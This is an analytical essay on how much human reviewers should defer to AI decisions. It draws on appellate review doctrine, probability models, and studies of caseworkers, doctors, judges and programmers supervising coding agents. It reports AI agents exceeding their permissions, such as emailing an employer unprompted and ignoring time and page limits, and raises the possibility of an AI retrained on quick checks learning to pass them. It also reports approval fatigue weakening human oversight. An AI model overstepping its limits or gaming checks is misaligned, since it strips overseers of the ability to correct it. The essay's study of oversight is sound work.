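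A supervisor of such an agent could reasonably accept its report that the code ran and decide for herself whether the results support the conclusion. She would need evidence to justify that division, because intuition about what AI finds hard is unreliable. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven colleagues who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix, but this did not happen. When courts ask who is "better positioned" to answer a question, they mostly rely on their own sense of what judges do well. Overseers of AI have less basis for such a judgment, and the answer may change with the next version of the system.

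### The cost of a second look

A trial takes days of a judge's time, and an appeals court that repeated it would roughly double that time. An AI's decision takes very little to produce, and most of the work lies in checking it. Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can generate research papers cheaply, but a thorough review of one takes an expert days, which is why they studied only two.

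Reviewers with too much to read also make less reliable decisions. Kirgis and colleagues cite NeurIPS, a large AI conference, which had two committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A fresh decision by a hurried reviewer may therefore be little better than the decision it replaces.

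This argument supports rationing review, but it only weakly supports trusting the AI. Courts also defer to spare the winning side from having to argue its case again. But nobody has spent months persuading the AI, and running it again costs almost nothing, so a reviewer has less finished work to protect.

The shortage of reviewers is also partly a choice. A food-assistance office gets only as many claims as people file. If it bought an AI and moved its caseworkers from deciding claims to checking them, they could re-read about as many as they used to decide. The office runs short of reviewers when it cuts staff to save money or uses the AI to produce more decisions than before. In research and programming, where an AI can produce as much work as anyone asks for, even an employer willing to hire many reviewers would have too few. It makes sense there to choose carefully what to review, and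 the courts' experience suggests giving priority to questions whose answers will apply again.

### The same mistake everywhere

Appellate courts decide questions of law afresh partly because trial judges would otherwise disagree. Manchanda and colleagues found that similar bail cases ended the same way 76 percent of the time when one magistrate heard them, but only about 55 percent when different magistrates did. Their models of two magistrates predicted different decisions in 94 percent of cases involving people aged 24 or younger. If every magistrate had followed one AI system, a defendant's freedom would have depended less on which magistrate heard the case.

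A single AI system repeats its mistakes just as consistently. Suppose it misreads the pay slips of one large employer, whose workers file 2 percent of a state's claims. Among 17,500 claims, it would make the same mistake 350 times. Finding one would let the office find and correct them all, whereas finding one of 350 unrelated mistakes by twenty caseworkers would reveal almost nothing about the rest. If a reviewer re-reads 100 claims chosen at random, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one contains the AI's mistake (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰), though she still has to notice it.

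The AI's way of reading those pay slips works as a rule for every worker at that firm, even though each slip looks like a small question of fact on which a reviewer might defer. In *Lakeridge*, the Supreme Court favoured de novo review when the answer would guide later cases, and the same reasoning supports a fresh look at anything an AI does repeatedly. Saving reviewers' effort is a better reason to defer when a decision is wrong only for one unusual family, although the mistake is just as serious for that family.

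Any uniformity an AI system provides is also limited to that system. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment that collected 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other side can be fully compensated. With no lawyer involved, GPT-5 advised breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9 percent of the time. Two states that bought different systems could treat identical families in opposite ways, and a state could suddenly change its own practice by switching supplier. No equivalent of an appeals court settles disagreements between AI products, so an office has to decide the disputed point itself.

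An AI's mistake can also affect later cases. A judge may punish a lawyer who relies on a faulty AI answer, but if a judge relies on one, "it could become precedent", Schlegel told Smith and Sanders (2026) in *AI in the Judiciary*.

### Competence without authority

The reasons so far concern competence. Vermeule's other ground for deference is authority, which doesn't depend on being right. A trial judge's findings get clear-error review even if he is bad at assessing witnesses, because his office gives him the job of finding facts. An agency gets its power from a statute. An AI has only the power someone has delegated to it, and that person can take it back.

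Paar (2026) argues in *Justice Not Found* that an AI is not fit to judge people just because its opinions read like a judge's. In his lecture, Posner said that human judges belong to a structure of higher and lower courts and respond to political and social pressure, all of which would be hard to reproduce. If a case is so close that it could go either way, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". A better-calibrated AI would not satisfy him, since such a case may have no right answer.

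American courts usually defer to legislatures because voters can remove the people who pass bad laws. Since a footnote in a 1938 case, courts have looked more closely at laws that harm minorities whom the political process fails to protect. In *Democracy & Distrust in an Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Sonia Katyal (2026) argues that government AI often has the same defect as that process. Private companies build it, often from data that represents minorities badly, and the people it affects have little say.

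A 27-year-old woman in West Virginia with severe developmental disabilities had her Medicaid funding fall from $130,000 to $72,000 after a contractor started using a secret algorithm. She could no longer afford to live in her family home. A federal court sided with her because the contractor did not disclose which factors the algorithm used or give reasons specific to her. The contractor may have had permission to calculate budgets, but that was not a reason to trust its algorithm without an explanation.

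*Skidmore* suggests that an AI's answer can deserve some deference even though the AI has no authority, since judges had to consider the wage official's view even though it could not bind them. A caseworker has a similar reason to consider an accurate AI's answer, just as people rely on thermometers, which have no authority either. But because the AI lacks authority, she need not accept its answer if she still thinks it wrong after giving it weight.

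A legislature could give the AI more authority than that by providing that the system's income figure stands unless it is clearly wrong. A caseworker who accepted a doubtful figure would then be obeying the legislature. The legislature could later withdraw that authority, but a delegation can bind a reviewer while it lasts. Congress can also withdraw an agency's power, yet courts accepted agencies' readings of statutes for forty years. But someone entitled to delegate this authority must choose to do so, and an office does not make that choice by buying software that fills in the income box by default.

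Schlegel's objection to deferring to a bot might remain even then. Some people believe that a person who stands to lose her freedom or her food money is entitled to have a human decide, however accurate the machine is. If they are right, deference to an AI should not be binding in such cases. A human decision-maker could still use the AI's answer as evidence, as long as she really made up her own mind.

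### An AI's reading of its own permissions

Suppose the food-assistance office tells its AI to decide claims from ordinary households and refer unusual ones to a caseworker. The office also lets the AI contact employers to confirm wages. The claimant lives with a brother who cooks for himself. The AI treats the household as ordinary, emails the brother's employer and denies the claim. Whether the AI was allowed to take these steps depends on what "unusual" means and whose employers it could contact, and so far only the AI has decided those questions.

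Such questions will keep coming up because no instruction covers every case. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models to judges for this reason. A model has to interpret language that people wrote before they knew what situations would arise, and then choose among possible actions. Caputo draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who thought that rule-makers are handicapped because they don't know what will happen and haven't settled exactly what they want.

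An office can review its AI's reading of such limits leniently, as in *Arlington*, or set the limits itself and leave the AI to choose within them, as in *Loper Bright*. The office has to pick one, even if it never thinks of the choice in those terms.

One reason for fresh human review is that a mistake can remove the check that would have corrected it. A caseworker may catch a wage the AI miscalculated, but if the AI wrongly decides that it need not refer a claim, the claim may never reach her. Some oversteps are also impossible to undo, like the email that told an employer about the family's application. And the overseer is usually better placed than the AI to say what the instruction meant, because she or a colleague wrote it. A court trying to work out what Congress meant decades ago has no such help.

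AI agents also misapply clear limits. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents how long to spend exploring ideas before settling on one, and the agents ignored the rule. One had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled after five. Both final papers ran onto a tenth page, although the conference allowed nine. These agents were careless and gained nothing obvious from it. An AI that wanted more freedom would be a more serious problem, and would strengthen the case against letting it define its own powers.

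The best reply, which also holds for an AI, is Scalia's argument in *Arlington* that questions of authority are not a separate category. If the AI has permission to deny claims "according to the rules", every misreading of a rule is also an act outside its permission, so a reviewer who decided all questions of permission afresh would decide everything afresh. An agent that does hundreds of things a day would have to stop and ask about most of them, and its overseer would soon approve requests without reading them.

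The person who wrote the instruction may not be a neutral interpreter either. After a complaint, an office might claim that it had always meant "unusual" to include siblings, or that it never had, depending on which answer would save it money. Under *Kisor*, courts do not defer to an agency that adopts a convenient interpretation like this in a lawsuit. An AI that stuck to the ordinary meaning of the words might treat the claimant more fairly than its overseer would.

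Scalia's objection is strongest against reviewing each act separately. An office can avoid much of the difficulty by separating what a permission means in general from how it applies to one family, as courts do with mixed questions. A person should decide afresh whether "unusual" households include adult siblings who cook separately, because the question recurs and one answer settles it for every claim. Whether a particular brother cooks separately is a question of fact, and the AI's finding on it can have as much weight as its accuracy justifies. If the office publishes its answer on what "unusual" means before the next dispute, it will also be harder for the office to change the meaning to suit itself.

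Some limits need no interpretation, and a program can enforce them. Software that counted pages would have stopped both research agents at nine pages. When a limit does need interpretation, the AI should weigh the delay of asking against the harm of a mistake. If it is unsure whether it may email an employer, it should ask first, because nobody can take the email back. If it is unsure which of two folders it may sort a file into, it can go ahead and let the caseworker correct it later.

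## How much weight should a reviewer give an AI's decision?

If an AI's finding deserves as much weight as its accuracy justifies, an office needs a rule, based on that accuracy, for when to overturn the AI's decisions. For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a family qualifies for food assistance, the office can derive one from basic probability. The food-assistance figures below are invented.

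### When the reviewer and the AI disagree

Suppose again that 900 of an AI's 1,000 denials are right. The caseworker decides every claim for herself, and she is right 80 percent of the time, whether the AI was right or wrong. She will disagree with 180 of the 900 right denials and 80 of the 100 wrong ones. The AI is right in 180 of those 260 disagreements, or 69 percent.

In general, if the AI is right with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *r*, the odds that the AI is right when they disagree are

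*a*(1 − *r*) to *r*(1 − *a*).

The odds are even when the two are equally accurate, and otherwise they favour the more accurate one. Multiplying the probabilities assumes that errors are independent, meaning the caseworker is no more likely to go wrong on claims the AI got wrong than on others.

If the caseworker knew only these averages, she should sign every denial without reading the files. Review can still help because she is surer about some claims than about others.

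### How sure the reviewer must be

Let *c* be the probability that a denial is wrong, judging by the file alone and giving the AI no credit. To take the AI's record into account, she multiplies her odds that the denial is wrong, *c*/(1 − *c*), by the AI's odds of being wrong, (1 − *a*)/*a*. She should overturn the denial if the expected harm of leaving it is greater than the expected harm of reversing it, which is true when

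*c*/(1 − *c*) > *a*/(1 − *a*) × (cost of a wrong reversal / cost of a wrong affirmance).

If the AI is 90 percent accurate and both kinds of error do equal harm, the reviewer needs odds of more than 9 to 1 to overturn a denial, so she must be over 90 percent sure. If wrongly denying a family does five times as much harm as wrongly paying one, she needs only odds of more than 1.8 to 1, or about 64 percent.

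| Share of the AI's denials that are right | Confidence needed, equal costs | Confidence needed if a wrong affirmance costs five times as much |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 23% |
| 80% | 80% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 64% |
| 99% | 99% | 95% |

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) derives how confident a worker must be in her own answer to override an AI's. If both choices have equal downsides, her confidence must match the AI's accuracy. The paper then considers an employer who penalises visible reliance on the AI, which lowers this cutoff. If the penalty is worth 5 percentage points of accuracy to her, she will override a 90 percent accurate AI once she is 85 percent sure. Rewarding reliance raises the cutoff. An office can therefore change its standard of review just by changing how it evaluates its caseworkers.

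Some of the thresholds are below one-half, so the caseworker should sometimes overturn a denial even though her own reading of the file slightly favours it. For MiDAS the threshold would have been lower still, because only 7 percent of the fraud findings that Michigan reviewed held up. If wrongly upholding a finding and wrongly overturning one were equally bad, a reviewer should have overturned any fraud finding unless the file alone made her at least 93 percent sure of fraud.

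De novo review sets the threshold at one-half, however accurate the first decision-maker is. For a 90 percent accurate AI, that threshold is right if upholding a wrong decision does nine times as much harm as reversing a correct one. This is one way to understand *Bose*, where the Supreme Court closely reviewed a question that a trial judge was well placed to answer. It also gives Judge Schlegel an argument for fresh review that holds even if AI is reliable, though only for decisions where wrongly upholding the AI does far more harm than wrongly reversing it.

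Clear-error review sets the same high threshold for good and bad trial judges. An office could instead set a threshold for each kind of question, based on the AI's record on that kind. It would have to tell caseworkers whether "firmly convinced" describes their view before or after they take the AI's record into account. If a caseworker already doubts herself because the AI is usually right, and then waits until she is 90 percent sure it is wrong, she has counted its record twice. Once she has allowed for that record, being more than 50 percent sure is enough to override the AI if wrongly overriding it would do as much harm as wrongly deferring to it.

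The formula also works only if the question has a right answer. If the rules let an office accept or refuse a late pay slip, neither choice is a mistake, so the AI has no accuracy rate to put into the formula.

### Accuracy in each direction

The right value of *a* is the AI's accuracy on the kind of answer under review, which may differ from its overall accuracy. Suppose 500 of 1,000 claimants qualify. One AI wrongly denies 50 of them and wrongly approves 50 of the 500 who don't qualify, so 90 percent of its denials and 90 percent of its approvals are right. A second AI wrongly denies 75 and wrongly approves 25. It is also right 90 percent of the time overall, but only 86 percent of its denials are right, compared with 94 percent of its approvals. A caseworker who used 90 percent for both would defer too much to the second AI's denials and too little to its approvals.

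In *Judicial Auditing*, Spitzer and Talley (2000) model the same distinction in how higher courts review lower ones. A higher court that worries about imprecision tends to review decisions evenhandedly. One that worries about ideological bias considers which way the lower court ruled, so a judge known to favour employers would get a closer look when an employer wins. The second AI's denials call for similar scrutiny, even if nobody meant it to lean towards denial.

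### Overturning only in clear cases

Now suppose the caseworker is 95 percent accurate on the half of the claims where the file is clear, and 65 percent accurate on the rest. The AI's accuracy is the same on both halves. She could decide every claim afresh, overturn the AI only on the clear claims, or accept all of its decisions.

| Policy | Share of correct decisions, AI 90% accurate | Share of correct decisions, AI 60% accurate |
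|---|---|---|
| Decide every claim afresh | 80% | 80% |
| Overturn only in plain cases | 92.5% | 77.5% |
| Accept every AI decision | 90% | 60% |

With the better AI, the selective policy beats both the others. She is more accurate than the AI on the half of the claims she decides herself (95 percent against 90), and the AI is more accurate than she is on the difficult half she leaves to it (90 percent against 65). With the worse AI, she should decide every claim herself, because she is still more accurate on the difficult claims (65 percent against 60). The selective policy is best whenever the AI's accuracy is between 65 and 95 percent.

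That range is wide, which makes the policy look safer than it is. Plain files may be easy for the AI too. If the AI were right on 98 percent of the plain claims and 82 percent of the others, accepting all its decisions would still give 90 percent accuracy, but the selective policy would give only 88.5 percent. Fatigue could have a similar effect. If the caseworker's accuracy on plain claims fell to 85 percent by late afternoon, the policy would give 87.5 percent. She also has to know which files are plain, and the policy saves time only if she can tell without reading them closely.

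### Agreement and shared mistakes

A caseworker's agreement with an AI is weaker confirmation when the two tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose the AI is right 90 percent of the time and the caseworker 95 percent. If their errors are independent, both are right on 85.5 percent of claims and both are wrong on 0.5 percent, so when they agree they are right 99.4 percent of the time. If the caseworker errs only where the AI does, perhaps because both rely on the same misleading letter, she is right whenever they disagree. But both are then right on 90 percent of claims and both are wrong on 5 percent, so when they agree they are right 94.7 percent of the time. That is slightly below the caseworker's own 95 percent, so their agreement gives no added reason to trust the answer.

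Shared errors can also make a weaker reviewer useless. If the caseworker who is right 80 percent of the time makes every mistake the AI makes, she will uphold all 100 wrong denials and overturn 100 correct ones.

People seem to have trouble with the cases that AI gets wrong. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) used more than 41,000 human judgements from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes. The paper simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI answer separately, and a second person, who has not seen the AI's answer, settles any disagreement. When the AI was right, the second person agreed with it 71 percent of the time. When it was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47 percent of the time. If human errors were unrelated to the AI's, those two percentages should have been about the same. An office that used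 its caseworkers' average accuracy to estimate how many AI mistakes they would catch would therefore expect too many.

The procedure can still be worth using. With independent errors, its accuracy is

*ra* + *r*²(1 − *a*) + *ra*(1 − *r*).

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the person is right and the second person agrees with her, and where only the AI is right and the second person agrees with it. With *a* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.8, the total is 92.8 percent, better than the AI alone, and a second person reviews 26 percent of the cases. In the real datasets, where errors were not independent, the procedure beat showing people the AI's advice every time by about 4.5 percentage points overall, partly because people use advice badly. It needed the second person in 22 to 49 percent of cases.

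Using a second AI as the reviewer would be cheaper, but AI models share many mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. The correlation between human forecasters' errors is typically 0.1 to 0.3. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 percent of the questions, but the vote often missed it because models that were wrong tended to pick the same wrong answer.

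Better models may not solve this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of questions, compared with a third by chance. This kind of agreement was more common among more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure. It still makes sense to review a decision when a second AI disagrees with it, but the second AI's agreement is a poor reason to skip the review.

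### Counting the same evidence twice

Two sources can also be wrong together because they looked at the same evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) measures this overlap as the share of the AI's information that the human already has. When there is no overlap, agreement can be very informative. In the paper's example, one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of real cases and raise a false alarm on 1 percent of healthy patients. If only one of them has examined the patient and flags the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5 percent, but if both flag it independently, the chance is 83 percent.

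When a reviewer and an AI rely on some of the same evidence, the reviewer may mistakenly treat the AI's view as separate evidence. Suppose a caseworker estimates a household's income from ten equally reliable documents, and an AI makes its own estimate from four of those ten. The AI's estimate adds no information, so she should ignore it. If she instead averages the two estimates in proportion to the number of documents behind each, she counts the four shared documents twice, and in this model her expected squared error rises by 12 percent. A reviewer who combined the evidence correctly would never do worse because she had seen the AI's answer.

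Amin and colleagues work out what happens as the AI improves while the human goes on making this mistake. With little overlap, she does better with the AI's help at first, and eventually the AI does better alone. With moderate overlap, a weak AI makes her decisions worse, so the office should keep its answer from her until it improves. With high overlap, the AI's help is never the best option, so the office should go straight from relying on her to relying on the AI. These results assume she never learns to allow for the overlap. In comments to MIT IDE, the economist Alex Moehring suggested another remedy, training AI systems to concentrate on information that people are not already using.

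### Whether to look at all

The calculations so far assume that someone has read the file, but an office may not have time to do that for every denial. *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (Shavell, 1995) explains why legal systems let the losing party start an appeal. Losers often have some idea whether the court made a mistake, so if they decide when to appeal, the higher court can concentrate on the cases most likely to be wrong. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 families object to their denials, including 80 of the 100 whom the AI wrongly denied. Re-reading those 200 files would give the caseworker a chance to correct most of the mistakes with a fifth of the work.

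The objections also change how sure she needs to be. Only 120 of the 200 contested denials are right, so *a* is now 60 percent, and her threshold falls from 90 percent to 60 if the two kinds of error are equally bad. Scholars disagreed about whether a court may reason this way. Shavell assumed in his model that appeals judges look only at what happened at trial and infer nothing from the fact that someone appealed. Edward Schwartz criticised that assumption in *A Comment on the Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, but Shavell did not think it a problem in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). *Appealing judgments* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2000) presents a model in which the appeals court does learn from the defendant's choice.

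Taking objections into account is sound as long as they remain selective. If families learned that objecting lowered the threshold, more families with weak claims would object, and if all 1,000 did, *a* would be back at 90 percent. Objections are also less useful when families know little about the decision. A family that receives a one-word denial can't tell that the AI counted a brother's wages, so it has little of the information Shavell's argument depends on.

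Even a contested decision may not be worth a full review. *On the Design of the Appeals Process* (Shavell, 2010) gives an example in which a full appeal costs society $100,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The court can first take a preliminary look for $20,000, which will show whether the chance of reversal is 10 or 90 percent. If the initial chance is 15 percent, even the preliminary look costs more than it is worth, but at 25 percent it is worth taking. These figures imply that a preliminary look is the best choice between about 23 and 69 percent, and that above 69 percent the court should go straight to a full appeal.

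With those numbers, nobody would review a batch of denials if a tenth of them were wrong. But a caseworker can compare an income figure with four pay slips in a couple of minutes, and a wrong denial costs a family months of food money, so an office's thresholds should be much lower. Reversing a denial is also worth more if the AI repeats its mistakes, as with the large employer's pay slips.

Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of an appeal leads adjudicators to decide better, often without anyone having to appeal. Reviewing an AI doesn't automatically bring this benefit, because the AI's decisions improve only if someone uses the reversals to correct or retrain it. Retraining on quick reviews also carries a risk. *Reviewing Fast or Slow* (Hirsch, Kastellec and Taboni, 2025) shows in a formal model that a higher court's power to reverse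 quickly can make lower courts more obedient but can also distort their decisions. An AI retrained on the results of two-minute checks might similarly get better at passing them than at deciding claims.

### Learning to defer

Computer scientists call the study of how to divide cases between people and machines "learning to defer". "Defer" here means almost the opposite of what it means in law, because the AI defers by handing a case to a person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) traces one line of this research to work by Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri in 2016, and credits Madras and colleagues with taking the human expert's own decisions into account. The simplest system hands over a case if the person's expected accuracy on it exceeds the AI's by more than a margin that accounts for the person's time.

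A policy based on accuracy in the particular case can differ greatly from one based on average accuracy. Suppose the AI is right on 97 percent of claims from employees, who make up four-fifths of claimants, and on 62 percent of claims from the self-employed, which makes it right 90 percent of the time overall. The caseworker is right 80 percent of the time on both groups, so judging by average accuracy, the AI's decision should stand whenever they disagree. But if all self-employed claims go to her instead, overall accuracy rises to 93.6 percent, and she reads only 200 of every 1,000 files.

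Handing the whole case to a human can waste the AI's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives a medical example in which the AI has a patient's vital signs and a human expert can get the patient's history. Choosing one of them to decide gives an accuracy between the two, while adding the history to the AI's calculation does better. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) tests having people review only part of a case. The AI's assessment combined with reviewers' answers on two well-chosen aspects predicted the final decision about as well as reviewers' answers on all ten aspects alone. This gives some support to the courts' practice of splitting a decision into questions and reviewing them differently.

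Many systems use the AI's own confidence to choose which cases people review. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (Muric and Minton, 2026) uses two confidence cutoffs. The system accepts cases above the upper cutoff, rejects those below the lower one and sends the rest to people. Moving the cutoffs apart sends more cases to review, but beyond some point the extra review achieves very little.

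*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) tested a policy of this kind on people checking whether statements were true. The researchers first measured how often people were right at each level of AI confidence. Under the policy, the AI decided at the levels where it alone was more accurate than people who could see its assessment, and people decided the uncertain statements. In a second experiment, this did better than either full automation or leaving every decision to people. The AI was GPT-4o, from 2024. When they recalculated for GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best policy still sent some statements to people but was only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

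That seriously challenges routine human review of factual questions. But the participants were untrained, and a caseworker can also phone the claimant for facts that are not in the file, which an AI cannot learn by reading the file better.

A policy based on the AI's confidence also depends on that confidence being lower when the AI is more likely to be wrong. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a system that misses some mistakes. When the AI flagged 60 percent of the errors it could detect and reviewers looked only at flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reached their target. When reviewers also did some ordinary checking of unflagged cases, 25 did. Even when the AI flagged every detectable error, ordinary checking raised the number from 21 to 27. The reviewers' skill mattered about as much as the AI's. When they corrected 60 percent of the real errors they reviewed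 instead of 80 percent, 17 jurisdictions reached their target without ordinary checking and 24 with it.

All these methods need estimates of accuracy, and an office that reviews selectively gets them from unrepresentative cases. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) describes a system that gets feedback on its accuracy only after a person reviews a case, and each case it hands over lengthens the queue. An AI that is wrong but highly confident about one employer's pay slips would never send them to a caseworker, so its measured accuracy would stay high. The office would discover the mistake only if someone objected or a caseworker opened files that the AI had marked as safe.

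## How well do people judge when to overrule an AI?

To apply the accuracy formula, a caseworker would have to know roughly how often the AI is right, judge how sure she is of her own answer, and act on the comparison. Researchers can test whether people do this well by giving them questions with known answers and an AI that is sometimes wrong. In these tests, people both accept wrong answers from the AI (over-deference, or automation bias) and reject right ones (under-deference).

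*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) found both mistakes in a test of 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers advise people applying for food assistance, while government officials decide the claims. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's SNAP rules. A control group of 31 had no help, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers fixed the suggestions in advance, so they controlled how many were wrong.

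| Chatbot's suggestions | Caseworkers' accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| 53–73% right | 57% |
| 80–93% right | 73% |
| 96–100% right | 76% |

The chatbots helped on average, but the caseworkers were poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. On the questions the control group found easiest, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by two-thirds, so caseworkers gave up answers they would probably have got right alone. On the hardest questions, the control group got 22 percent right, and caseworkers with a chatbot that was always right got only 65 percent, which means they rejected the correct suggestion about a third of the time. A caseworker who knew she had one of the best chatbots should have rejected a suggestion only if she was almost certain it was wrong.

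The researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, and more than a third failed an attention check. In an office with a policy manual at hand, they might have caught more of the wrong suggestions. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* describes a 14-week pilot of a caseworker chatbot in Los Angeles. People tended to use the chatbot less over time, and those who stop asking an AI also miss its good advice.

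*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 earlier experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Combinations were more promising on tasks where people already outperformed the AI, according to MIT Sloan. The caseworkers with the best chatbots fit this pattern, since they would have scored at least 96 percent by accepting every suggestion. As AI improves, people will outperform it on fewer tasks, and a reviewer who can't tell its good answers from its bad ones will more often make the result worse.

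### Doctors

Training doctors in how AI fails does not stop them from following bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI and evaluating its output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower for diagnostic reasoning than the others, after statistical adjustment. This gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors lowered scores only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those three was about 28 points.

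Experience helps somewhat. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 percent to 20 among the least experienced radiologists and from 82 percent to 46 among the most experienced. The AI was fake and unusually error-prone, but people using any accurate AI will also see a run of right answers before a wrong one.

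Doctors who agree with a wrong AI might have made the same mistake without it, so their agreement doesn't prove deference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often that happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant generated possible diagnoses in all of them, but the doctors could see its suggestions in only some. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56 percent of the time if they had seen it and 39 percent if they hadn't. More than two-thirds of the apparent deference might therefore have happened anyway, and the remaining difference could be due to chance. The right diagnosis was among the doctors' top three 75 percent of the time with the assistant and 62 percent without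 it. One author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest example of under-deference. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 American doctors, half of them with access to an AI model, worked through up to six written cases. The doctors with access scored 76 percent and the others 74, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and two co-authors found in 2023 that radiologists gave an AI's predictions too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own reading, which is the double counting that Amin and colleagues later modelled.

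It is only partly clear why doctors defer too much to AI in some studies and too little in others. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more when an AI's answer is harder to check, and that junior doctors and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong answers. Experimental design also matters, because a trial that plants errors in the AI's answers mostly tests whether doctors accept bad advice, while one that uses a strong, unaltered model mostly tests whether they ignore good advice.

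Results from real clinics may differ again. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a field trial in which researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. They could not tell the two sets apart, which is evidence against doctors copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. The comparison does not show what the doctors did when the chatbot was wrong.

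### Judges

Judges who use risk-scoring tools show much less sign of over-deference. *Man and machine* describes the first randomised field trial of such a tool, the PSA, covering 1,891 cases. Judges who saw the tool's recommendation followed it 70 percent of the time. Measured by who went on to reoffend, their decisions were no more accurate than those of judges who did not see it.

Overriding advice is a mistake only when the advice is better than the judge's own view, and the PSA had done worse than unaided judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied when overriding an algorithm improves bail decisions. Some of the 62 judges in their study did better than the algorithm's recommendations. These judges made good use of details in the case reports, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The less accurate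 judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of misconduct before trial.

Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia judges' departures from a sentencing algorithm varied with defendants' age, marital status, employment and race, and that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the algorithm's advice implied. The algorithm's influence also shrank over time. Sentencing algorithms like this one are mostly simple formulas that add up points for a few factors, such as age and criminal record. A judge may find it easier to disagree with a score than with a fluent page of reasoning about the defendant, so judges may resist newer AI less.

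In 2022, Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Drawing on the research then available, he argued that people can't reliably do what these policies expect of them, and that a promise of human oversight can make a faulty algorithm seem acceptable. Later experiments mostly support his first point. The better bail judges are an exception, but an office would need data on each reviewer's overrides to know whether it had any reviewers like them.

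### People who supervise software agents

Companies that make AI coding tools can record how programmers supervise them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. By default, it originally asked permission before each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 percent of these requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

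Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests, a decline often called approval fatigue.

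The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so developers might be more careful on their own machines. Anthropic also published the figures to support replacing the approval requests with its own automated check. But even if developers on real projects rejected dangerous commands three times as often, they would still approve most of them.

People scrutinise some requests far more closely than others. Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code proposes. A plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the higher rate does not prove that they are better at spotting mistakes in plans. Still, one decision about a plan affects dozens of later commands. Courts reserve their closest review for the questions with the widest effects, and these users seem to do something similar without being told to.

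Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let an AI agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns, compared with 5 percent for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

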